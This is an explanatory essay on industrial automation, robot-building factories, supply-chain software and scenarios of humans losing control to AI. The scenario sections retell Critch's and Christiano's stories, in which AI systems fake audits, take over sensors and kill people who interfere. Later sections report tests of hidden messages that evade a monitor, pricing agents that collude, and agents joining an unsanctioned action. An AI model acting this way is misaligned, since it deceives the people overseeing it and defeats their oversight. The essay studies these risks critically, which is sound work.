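Waymo also limits where the cars go. It took them off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and restored access gradually from the end of July. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, as one might expect when a service enters new cities. Collisions in California nevertheless fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters in Hubbard's data, which include even minor contact. The cars also need people to look after them between trips, and a depot worker in Reist (2026), *Cleaning Up Poop*, describes human faeces on the back seat.

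Driverless road freight started later and is smaller. The American company Aurora began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. Motorways are simpler than city streets because they have no pedestrians and few junctions, though a loaded lorry needs much more room to stop than a car. Driving is also only part of the driver's job. Workers still have to load the trailer, secure the cargo, refuel and check the tyres and brakes at each end of the route.

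### Factories without staff

A lights-out factory runs with nobody inside it. The method suits metal cutting particularly well. In the evening a worker loads a rack with identical blanks, and overnight a robot feeds them into a machine tool one at a time. Sensors stop the machine if a cutter breaks, and the morning shift collects the parts. Fanuc, a Japanese company whose products include robots, has run parts of its factories in roughly this way since the 1980s.

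Such a process works unattended because the blanks are rigid and identical, and because the machine can measure what it has made. People still set up each new job, replace worn tools and repair breakdowns, but they can do most of it in the daytime. Assembly is harder to run unattended, because a cable never hangs in quite the same position twice and a screw that goes in at a slight angle can ruin the part. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that at Agile Robots in Munich, where robots help to assemble other robots, people still make the hands and do the final assembly.

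### UBTECH in Liuzhou

The most ambitious recent claim about robots making robots comes from UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can use the same shelves, aisles and tools. On 12 September 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in the southern city of Liuzhou. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) describes the plant as "capable of producing" 10,000 robots a year, with one coming off the line every ten minutes.

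Both figures describe the factory's design, and it has not yet run long enough to confirm either. They are consistent with each other if the line runs for about 1,670 hours a year, or one eight-hour shift on 208 days. Running around the clock at the same pace, it would make more than 50,000 robots a year. MixNews, a Latvian news site, points out that ten minutes is the time between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. Testing alone takes more than four hours per robot, according to *‘Robots building robots’*, an account of the company's announcement in the state-run newspaper Global Times. At one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 would have to be under test at any moment.

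Demand may limit output before the machinery does. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size. If the new plant's industrial models all count as full-size, the plant could make full-size robots more than five times as fast as the company was selling them. Sales of full-size robots were about 20 times higher than a year earlier, so demand could catch up quickly, but the growth could also fade once the first customers have tried the machines.

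UBTECH claims that the factory "truly" achieves "robots building robots". Its humanoids unstack pallets, load goods and carry materials. Ordinary robot arms, lifting aids, driverless carts and human workers handle final assembly. Each humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, and according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese-language report *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, the arms help workers tighten them. MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. The tasks UBTECH has described suggest that the humanoids mainly fetch and carry.

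The software may matter more than the humanoids. UBTECH and Siemens developed a system that schedules production, sends materials to each workstation and records the parts and test results of every robot by its serial number. They also built a full virtual copy of the plant so that engineers could test changes before moving equipment. A planning system like this could run a factory with many workers or hardly any.

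The factory also depends heavily on other companies. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that without China's supply chain, mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage entirely. The factory has low "closure", the engineering term for how much of itself a self-copying factory can make, and using robots to carry boxes of motors to the assembly line does not raise it.

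### One job at BMW

Figure 02, a humanoid robot supplied by the American company Figure AI, did a narrow task at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It picked up metal parts and placed them in position for welding. According to MixNews, BMW reported in June 2026 that the robot had helped produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months of 2025.

The robot handled parts for that many cars, while people and conventional robots did the rest of the work. But it worked on a real production line for months and kept pace with the surrounding machines, whereas UBTECH's plant had only just opened when the company made its claims. A count of cars doesn't show how often somebody had to step in, which a manufacturer would need to know before letting such a robot work unattended. Success at one station also doesn't show that the same robot could learn the next one cheaply, and that flexibility is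 the main argument for giving a factory robot a human shape.

### How fast robot production is growing

China's output of industrial robots is a better guide to the present scale of the industry than any single factory. From January to July 2026 it came to 635,056, which was 28.5 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to official statistics that Global Times reports. If annual output kept growing at 28.5 percent, the time it would take to double would be

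ln 2 / ln 1.285 = 0.693 / 0.251 = 2.8 years.

The 0.251 is the continuous growth rate equivalent to 28.5 percent a year. Output in July was 30.2 percent higher than a year earlier, so growth showed no sign of slowing by then.

This is fast for a large manufacturing industry, but it doesn't show how quickly robots could double their numbers by copying themselves. Companies built more robots because customers wanted them, and they relied on human workers, bought-in parts and outside investment. The figure also measures annual production. The number of robots at work depends as well on how many older ones wear out and, in China, on how many are exported. Most industrial robots are arms that weld, lift or paint, and very few help to make other robots.

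### Who places the orders?

A mine and a factory that each run with few people are still only two separate operations unless they pass work to each other.

Inside a single company, this already happens over long distances. Rio Tinto's centre in Perth coordinates trucks and drills at 17 mines and a mostly autonomous railway that takes the ore to the coast. Staff in Perth also control port functions remotely. Ore can therefore travel from pit to port with no driver on any vehicle, though people at the consoles still supervise it and one owner has authority over every stage. UBTECH's scheduling system does something similar over a much shorter distance, between its warehouse and assembly stations.

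Software also places orders with other companies, usually by a simple rule. It tracks the stock of a part and orders more when the stock falls to a level called the reorder point:

reorder point = daily use × delivery time in days + safety stock.

Suppose the factory in the mining truck example uses 40 bearings a day, delivery takes 15 days, and the company wants 200 spare in case a shipment is late. When stock falls to the reorder point of 40 × 15 + 200 = 800 bearings, the purchasing software sends an order in a standard electronic format. The supplier's software checks the order against the agreed price, reserves the bearings and returns a delivery date. Companies have traded this way for decades, and normally nobody at either company needs to look at the order.

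However, people made the important decisions beforehand. A purchasing manager chose the supplier, negotiated the price and limited how much the software may spend, and an engineer tested samples of the bearing. The software decides only when to buy bearings and how many.

Software can also negotiate with suppliers. Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate payment terms and discounts with some of its suppliers, within limits that Walmart's staff set. A person at the supplier read the offers and replied. There is much less public evidence of two companies' agents agreeing a new supply contract without anyone on either side approving it. This may already happen unreported for cheap, standard goods, since companies have little reason to announce it. For a battery or a haul truck, the buyer also needs to know who will pay if the product catches fire, and few managers would let software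 settle that.

In the truck example, people would still do some of the work of getting manganese from the mine into a truck. Driverless trucks and trains could take the ore to the port, but a sales team would have arranged the contract with the refinery, and a crew would sail the ship. The battery maker's software might order refined manganese automatically, up to the quantity in its contract. At the truck factory, robots could carry the batteries to the line while workers connected the cables. Every stage would also need mechanics. UBTECH says its Walker S2 robot can change its own battery in about three minutes, but a robot that can do that still can't repair a worn gearbox.

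Routine trade can go on for months without managers' attention, but most of the automatic ordering would soon reach its limits if the factory were to double production. The orders would exceed the contracts, the supplier would need new equipment, and managers at several companies would have to agree on prices and commit money.

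## How do the scenarios of lost control unfold?

The best-known scenario of lost control in industry is the Production Web, from the AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). At present, a network of automated mines and factories stops growing when its contracts run out and managers have to negotiate new ones. The scenario begins with software that does the managers' work. Critch tells it in four versions, three slow and one fast, to show how humanity could die out through AI without any one person, company or machine causing it.

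### Management first

The first version starts with a new algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing software companies turn it into management assistants, which study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels between colleagues.

The software spreads because companies that refuse it fall behind. Suppose ten truck makers are the same size and nine of them adopt it. If each of the nine outgrows the tenth by 20 percent a year, the tenth company's market share falls from 10 percent to less than 2 percent in ten years. Its owners can foresee this, so they will probably adopt the software too, even if they would have preferred that no company use it.

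The most automated companies can answer offers faster and handle more deals at once. A small economy forms among such companies in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers also join, with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together these companies can operate without any outside input, so they have reached full closure. One of them adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years, robots and software replace the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

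Banks run by people now slow every deal, so the companies stop using ordinary money and pay one another in digital currencies. Auditors can no longer trace the payments. Governments see output rising and prices falling, but they can't work out how this is happening.

Few people complain at this stage, because goods are cheaper than ever. The low prices also protect the companies in court, because judges who assess a monopoly mainly by its effect on consumers have little reason to object. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

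Each company's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry. Its software's actual goals depend on millions of numbers that were adjusted during the early boom to produce good business results, and nobody can interpret those numbers. By the time people agree that these goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are everywhere and well defended. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until nobody is left.

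### Engineers first, or banks that keep up

In the second version, the software starts by writing code from engineers' instructions, and it replaces engineers before managers. Some companies use it to build their own negotiating programs. A later release decides what a company should build next and passes instructions to the coding software. The story then continues as in the first version.

The third version removes the point where intervention looks easiest. Some banks automate themselves and keep up with the payments, so the records survive. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries ask for less to attract the companies, and their economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the whole thing down, but no government does, because it would have to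 fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch concludes that the outcome doesn't depend on which agent takes which step. Managers may lose their jobs before or after engineers. New automated firms may replace the banks, or the banks may replace their own staff with software. The outcome requires only that software eventually does all these jobs and that governments eventually fall behind.

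The three stories help explain Critch's claim, but their shared ending can't establish it, since one person wrote them all. The third story relies on countries undercutting one another's rules, and it might end differently if the largest economies agreed on common rules.

### Competition as a control loop

Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the group keeps going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

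A robust process usually has a control loop, which is a mechanism that counteracts deviations. A thermostat does this when it turns on the heating in a cold room. In the Production Web, the deviation might be the tenth truck maker's decision to keep its human managers. Customers and investors respond by moving their money to cheaper rivals, and the share of trucks made under human management shrinks again. This can happen even if none of them wants an industry without people. Critch warns against treating the process itself as an agent with its own wishes.

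If Critch is right about the loop, shutting down or reforming one company achieves little because others take its place, as the remaining buyers would in the battery queue described earlier. Just as it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind, it can be easier to reduce competitive pressure on all companies at once. Critch recommends doing this alongside work on the individual systems, though he says researchers still have to clarify how much pressure would be tolerable.

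He makes a similar point about human oversight with a story about war. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and both promise to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other people decide after reading the machines' reports. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Having people decide makes no difference because they follow the same rule with the same faulty information.

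The loop may be weaker than it seems. Critch himself cites policy research that found past cases of industries competing to raise safety standards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety. Much probably depends on what buyers can see. A truck maker will lose customers if its trucks crash, but it may not lose them just because its managers no longer understand its supply chain, since the trucks are as good as before and cost less.

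### Factories that build factories

The fourth version of the Production Web takes about two years. On the first day, a fictional company launches a digital currency and gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language, hoping more trade will raise the currency's value. Programmers use the software to create decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which in this story find business partners, arrange deals between them and keep a share of the profits.

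Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60. They bargain for computing power and use it to become better at bargaining. By day 90, many can predict very reliably how companies and the stock market will behave. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

They then hire mining and construction companies to supply raw materials and build large, well-defended sites, and robot makers to build machines the DAOs designed. All this construction starts within six months. One DAO has 10,000 free houses built each day, rising to 100,000 by the end of the year, and gives cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because everything the DAOs do seems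 to help.

In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that mine, manufacture and build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day until its resources run out. If all of them kept working, their number would multiply by six every day, so

doubling time = 24 hours × 0.693 / ln 6 = 9.3 hours.

If each factory took up one hectare, the factories would grow from a single one to cover all the land on Earth in 13 days. The lunar factory in the NASA study would have needed a year to double. In Critch's scenario these events take months, and he takes no position on how fast they could really happen. He also doesn't explain how robots could build a mine, a refinery and a source of computer chips in six hours.

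He also told the story at this speed because computer scientists may find it easier to specify each step exactly when software makes nearly all the decisions. They can then study what changes when slower humans carry out some of the steps. He thinks self-copying factories are more likely if several organisations compete than if one is in charge, because competition favours whichever produces fastest.

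### An economy without customers

Five years before Critch's essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) whom such an economy would serve. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the chain a mother wants to drive her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, each time to raise profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Economic growth would look as healthy as ever, but the goods would no longer be made for people.

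The simplest case is a loop of two companies. One builds mining robots from steel, and the other uses them to mine ore and make steel, which it trades for more robots. If a robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and produces 30 tonnes before it wears out, it produces enough steel for three new ones, and the two companies can grow without outside customers. In practice, the loop would have to produce everything it uses, including the robots' chips and bearings.

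Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. Every chain of customers should therefore end with a person. He thinks the same is true of shareholders, though he is less sure. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would gain nothing from it.

The most plausible accident seems to be a gradual drift from the original purpose through many layers of suppliers. If each company passes on 99 percent of what its customer wanted and the errors build up, 37 percent of the original purpose is left after 100 layers (0.99^100). At 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent is left. Real errors would partly cancel out, and a supplier whose products are useless to its customer soon finds out. But the customer checks only whether the parts suit its own business, which may already have drifted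 away from anything people want.

If it did happen, laws might not help much. Alexander gave the example of a taxi app that takes payment in digital currency and offers a share of its income to anyone who lends it computing power. The app would keep running even if the police arrested its programmer. But he did not expect this future, because he thought an AI far more intelligent than people would probably emerge in a laboratory and transform the world before anyone could build an entire economy around such systems.

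### Judging machines by their results

AI researcher Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021, shortly after Critch's essay. Outer alignment means giving a system a training target that matches what people actually want. In this story, the systems are instead trained to make everything look good to the people checking.

In one scenario, AI systems run factories, shipping and construction, and investors put in a lot of money because they fear missing out. Soon people can no longer judge a factory design or an investment plan on its merits, so they judge by results, such as an account balance or the quality of the goods. Christiano describes a similar world in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* and explains why people would lose track of what the systems are doing. The systems have seen far more data about their own field than any person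 has, they think quickly, and there are very many of them. At present, people who install an AI system often have to understand it and its task quite well, but software may take over that work too.

The early failures in the story are embarrassing but easy to correct. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a fraud. A factory's software colludes with the auditing software to report excellent earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure that messages from the city still sound cheerful. People respond by penalising any system later caught deceiving them, and by adding more cameras, more sensors and a second layer of auditors to check the first.

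These measures work for years. By then, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Many people find this frightening, but no country dares to stop alone because its military would fall behind. People can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, since one AI inspector can be trained to find a problem in anything and another to find none. Eventually the machines take over the sensors, make them show that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

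Christiano did not think this scenario was the most likely one. In his story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. When a reader asked why no AI inspecting the plan would expose it in return for a reward, he replied that the plan must look harmless to people even after somebody has pointed out every catch, which he called more pessimistic than his own view. He also said that every AI system in his story is misaligned, whereas researchers disagree about whether aligned systems would prevent the Production Web.

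### The weakest steps

| Scenario | What has to be true | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Production Web, slow versions | Automation gives companies a lasting advantage. Together they can make all they need. Owners and governments act too late. The companies then consume what people need to live. | Companies that supplied people with cheap goods go on to destroy their land, water and air. |
| Production Web, fast version | Bargaining software outwits companies and governments within months. Nobody organises a response. Factories copy themselves from local materials. | Robots can build a complete factory in six hours. |
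| Ascended economy | Software can own and run companies. Some of them trade in a closed loop. People can't shut the loop down. | A loop that includes every necessary supplier forms by accident. |
| Christiano's story | People can check only results. Important systems learn to make results look good. Machines can eventually defeat every sensor. | Nobody, human or machine, can give a warning that people are able to verify. |

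The early steps of the slow scenarios are the easiest to believe. Companies adopt software that saves money, and managers already let it reorder parts such as bearings. Trade between automated companies is still mostly hypothetical.

Critch covers the last step of the Production Web in only a couple of sentences. Oxygen is his least convincing example of a resource that could run out. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels uses roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so it would last about 30,000 years at that rate. A rapidly growing industry would use oxygen faster, but would run out of coal, oil and gas long before it ran out of oxygen.

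The loss of land and water is a more plausible danger. Factories, mines and solar farms can occupy land that would otherwise grow food, and mines already compete with farms for water. But most farmland has an owner, so a company that wants it has to buy it, and owners can charge more as fields become scarce and food becomes expensive. For companies to take enough land to starve people, something else would have to go wrong. Perhaps millions of owners would sell one at a time without noticing how much land had been sold overall, or companies would seize land and no court or army would stop them.

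Critch also doesn't explain how companies that make building materials and machines acquire defences that a state can't overcome, or why states let them. His third version is more convincing on this point, since a government may hesitate to attack companies that feed its own citizens. That explains why people might fail to regain control, but not why companies that feed people would let them starve.

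People could lose control as in the Production Web scenario and still live, perhaps comfortably, on whatever the companies kept supplying.

### What a complete account would need

Sienicki and Sienicki examine how AI could end humanity much as engineers assess a dangerous machine, by asking how each part could fail and what would stop the failure from spreading. They apply the method more loosely than engineers do and don't estimate probabilities. They ask for separate evidence at every step, because showing that one failure can happen doesn't show that it would lead to the next.

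A scenario of sudden catastrophe must include the failure that starts it, how the damage spreads from one company or region to others, why the available safeguards don't stop it, and why the survivors can't recover. It must also specify the permanent result, which could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could lose that influence and still be healthy and materially comfortable.

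The passive loss of control described earlier needs no catastrophe, and it becomes permanent if people no longer have any realistic way to take their decisions back. The total probability of a permanent loss therefore has two parts:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

*E* is any of the three permanent losses, *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three losses if *C* happens. If, for illustration, the chance of *C* is 10 percent and *Q* is 95 percent, the chance that a catastrophe happens and a permanent loss follows is 0.5 percent. A 2 percent chance of a gradual, permanent loss without a catastrophe would add four times as much to the total chance of *E*.

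Most of the Production Web scenario describes a gradual loss of human influence, but it ends in extinction. To complete the gradual part, Critch would have to show that the loss is permanent. A long period without recovery is not enough, because people might still be able to rebuild using farms, power stations and skills outside the network. To complete the extinction part, he would need a cause of death that reaches everyone. People are widely scattered and depend on industry to very different degrees, so a collapse that killed most people in cities might spare many elsewhere.

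Dependence is the best-developed step in these scenarios, and Sienicki and Sienicki examine it in their discussion of off switches. A company may have the legal right and the physical means to turn off its planning software, yet be unable to operate without it. Trained staff and independent backups make turning it off less disruptive, provided that the backups don't rely on the same electricity, communications or software as the system they replace.

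Researchers can already measure parts of this. Sienicki and Sienicki propose estimating how often people detect a specified danger in time to act, and how often their intervention then succeeds. A mining company could also switch off its planning software for a week and record how much ore its staff still moved. The test would show whether the company could manage without the software, though not how a whole economy would cope.

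## What happens when automated systems interact without close supervision?

Automated systems can each do their job properly and still cause trouble together. The Production Web is an extreme scenario of this kind, but smaller failures have already happened in real markets and in experiments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into three kinds, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

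Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while two models without this training failed in 2. Driverless trucks from two manufacturers could block a mine's ambulance in the same way.

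Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for the rest. The four companies competing for batteries are an example. Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a set of simulations in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Piatti's group tested 15 models in GovSim in 2024, and even the best model avoided exhausting the resource only 54 percent of the time.

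Collusion is cooperation between agents at someone else's expense, as when sellers keep prices high and customers pay more.

### How a small change grows along a supply chain

Suppose customers buy 100 mining trucks a week. Deliveries take two weeks at every stage, so each company in the supply chain tries to keep two weeks' worth of demand in stock. When demand rises, its software orders enough to meet the new demand and to raise the stock to its new target:

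order = new demand + 2 × (new demand − old demand).

Truck sales now rise once, from 100 to 101. The truck factory orders batteries for 101 + 2 × 1 = 103 trucks. The battery maker sees demand rise by three, so it orders refined manganese for 103 + 2 × 3 = 109 trucks. The refinery sees demand rise by nine, so it orders ore for 109 + 2 × 9 = 127 trucks. A 1 percent rise in truck sales has become a 27 percent rise in ore orders. Each stage triples the change, so *n* stages multiply it by 3^*n*.

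The following weeks are just as bad for the mine. If orders travel up the whole chain within a week, they develop like this, measured in trucks' worth of material:

| Week | Truck sales | Battery orders | Manganese orders | Ore orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 103 | 109 | 127 |
| 2 | 101 | 101 | 97 | 73 |
| 3 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 109 |
| 4 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

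The mine's orders jump by 27 percent and then fall by more than 40 percent, even though truck sales change only once, by 1 percent, and every company follows a reasonable rule for avoiding shortages.

Researchers call this the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures it as the ratio of demand variability at two neighbouring stages. Companies also make it worse when they combine small orders into big ones, buy extra during a discount, or order more than they need because they expect a shortage.

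People are bad at avoiding the bullwhip effect, as business students have learned since the 1960s from a simulation called the Beer Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much to order, and they pay for both unsold stock and late deliveries. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments usually take two weeks.

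In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with language models. Customers bought four units a week at first and then eight. Each set of agents played the same 25-week game 30 times. Without any special help, two of the models beat the average of more than 100 students. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 percent lower, and those of Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model, were 77 percent lower. But the results varied a lot from one game to the next.

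| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

To find out where this variation came from, Long and colleagues split the variance of an agent's orders, *q*, into two parts:

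Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)].

*D* is the pattern of customer demand. The first part is the variation that customers cause, and the second is the variation that remains when customers behave identically every time. The team held demand at exactly four units a week, which makes the first part zero. The agents' orders still varied from game to game, and the differences grew over time and were larger closer to the factory. A supply chain run by such agents can therefore generate its own disturbances, even without a change in demand like the extra truck purchase in the earlier example.

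Long and colleagues tried to fix this by asking each agent for 10 and then 100 answers per decision and taking the most common one, but it had little effect. They conclude that the agents had poor ordering rules, such as overreacting to late deliveries or forgetting goods already on the way, and applied them again each time they were asked.

Training helped only when one model learned from all four positions in the chain. When each position had its own model, which learned only from its own costs, the trained agents did worse than untrained ones. The shared model cut average costs by 40 percent, even though each copy could see only its own stock and orders during the game. In the version that worked best, the researchers still scored each decision only by that position's later costs, so the benefit seems to have come from pooling experience, and a common goal may not have been necessary.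 Real companies might have trouble copying this, because few want to show their costs to suppliers.

The spending cap was simpler. It limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which prevented the largest panic orders. But the researchers knew the demand in advance. A company would have to estimate it, and a cap set too low could stop its agents from responding to a boom in demand.

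Sharing information doesn't solve the problem either. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croson and Donohue, in which letting human players see one another's stock reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it. Language models seem to use such information less well. In the experiments by Long and colleagues, telling every agent what customers had just bought reduced costs, but sharing information about stock often made the swings worse.

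Instructions and facts can also degrade as they pass along a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first, the model could answer about 96 percent of factual questions correctly from the text. After eight rewrites it could answer fewer than 60 percent, a loss of about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers at each step. Agents that pass on design requirements in ordinary language might lose details in this way, though a purchase order in a fixed format would lose much less.

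### Tight coupling and the flash crash

People can correct a growing error if they have time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems tightly coupled when one event leads to the next with no slack in which to intervene. Spare stock is one kind of slack. The truck factory that uses 40 bearings a day and keeps 200 spare has five days to find another supplier if a delivery fails. Software that cut the spare stock to 40 would save money in every month without a late delivery, but it would leave the managers only one day to find another supplier.

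Financial markets have much less slack than that. The flash crash began on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when major American share indices were already down more than 4 percent. They fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the joint report of the SEC and CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets.

A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that each minute the program sold contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy, but that afternoon it did not mean that. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some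 of the contracts, then passed them rapidly among themselves. Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this "hot potato" trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

Suppose 10,000 contracts are normally traded each minute. The program sells 900 a minute and needs 83 minutes to finish. If traders passing contracts back and forth raise the volume to 80,000 a minute, the program sells 7,200 a minute and finishes in about ten minutes, although the number of people who want to keep the contracts hasn't changed. The real sale took about 20 minutes, and Hammond and colleagues report that trading volume during the crash was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before.

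The fall spread to other markets. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, describes in *Crash Cart* how traders who look for price differences between markets moved to other exchanges, making the disruption widespread within minutes. He concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The exchange's computers then stopped futures trading for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no sale went through until an auction had set a new price. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, and the pause is now a famous example of a successful circuit breaker.

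Economists still argue about how much the fast traders contributed. Kyle points out that they held too few contracts to cause or prevent the crash, although they made it worse once they began selling what they had bought. Trading records suggest that they followed much the same strategies as on the three previous days. Someone supervising only one of these companies would probably have seen its software working normally, and could hardly have understood the whole market in the few minutes available.

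### Software that learns to keep prices high

Agents can also harm people by working well together. Suppose two mines sell manganese, and each earns $10,000 a week while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $18,000 in the first week, but its rival then retaliates and both earn only $4,000 a week for the next ten weeks. Over the eleven weeks, the mine earns $58,000 by undercutting, compared with $110,000 if both keep the price high. Software might arrive at the high price by trial and error, without the explicit agreement between managers that would be illegal in many countries.

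Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which each seller set prices using Q-learning. In this method, a program estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and corrects its estimates as profits come in. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't send each other messages, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level.

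High prices alone could just mean that the programs hadn't learned to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price, much as the two mines would. This is good evidence of collusion, but the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, which would take centuries for a company that changes its prices once a day.

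More evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt automatic pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software and couldn't see how it worked, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They reported in a 2020 draft that the software raised margins by 9 percent at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped a single adopter too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition.

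Language models could make collusion easier because their training data includes writing about price wars, and they can reason about a rival before the first sale. That doesn't guarantee high prices. In the first round of a pricing game in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), before either agent could retaliate, one charged 70 to test the market, while its competitor charged 40, made all 60 sales and earned 1,200. By contrast, when Fish and colleagues (2024) let language-model agents set prices repeatedly, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

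Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents divided commodities among themselves without being told to. In a real industry, one supplier might stop offering nickel while another stopped offering manganese. A regulator would struggle to tell this from ordinary specialisation.

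Reading agents' messages might not reveal an agreement between them. Hammond and colleagues describe a test by Motwani's group in which one language model had to send another a message hidden in harmless-looking text. GPT-4 got its message past an equally capable monitor 26 percent of the time. The researchers had asked it to do this, so the test doesn't show how often agents would do it unprompted.

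Unwanted cooperation can also occur outside markets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that hundreds of OpenAI agents under test had joined an unsanctioned action in July.

### Mistakes that copies have in common

Training a leading AI model costs so much that few companies can afford it, so agents with different names and owners may run on the same model. Having one of these agents check another's work adds less safety than a check by an independent system. Suppose a program that inspects welds misses 2 percent of dangerous cracks. If a second program also misses 2 percent, and its mistakes are independent of the first program's, only 0.04 percent of the cracks get past both. If the second program is an identical copy looking at the same images, it misses the same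 cracks, and 2 percent still get past both. In practice, the share missed by two different models would be somewhere in between, because they often learn from similar data.

Majority voting failed to improve Beer Game orders for a similar reason. A vote among a hundred answers from one model can remove random slips, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that appears in most of the answers.

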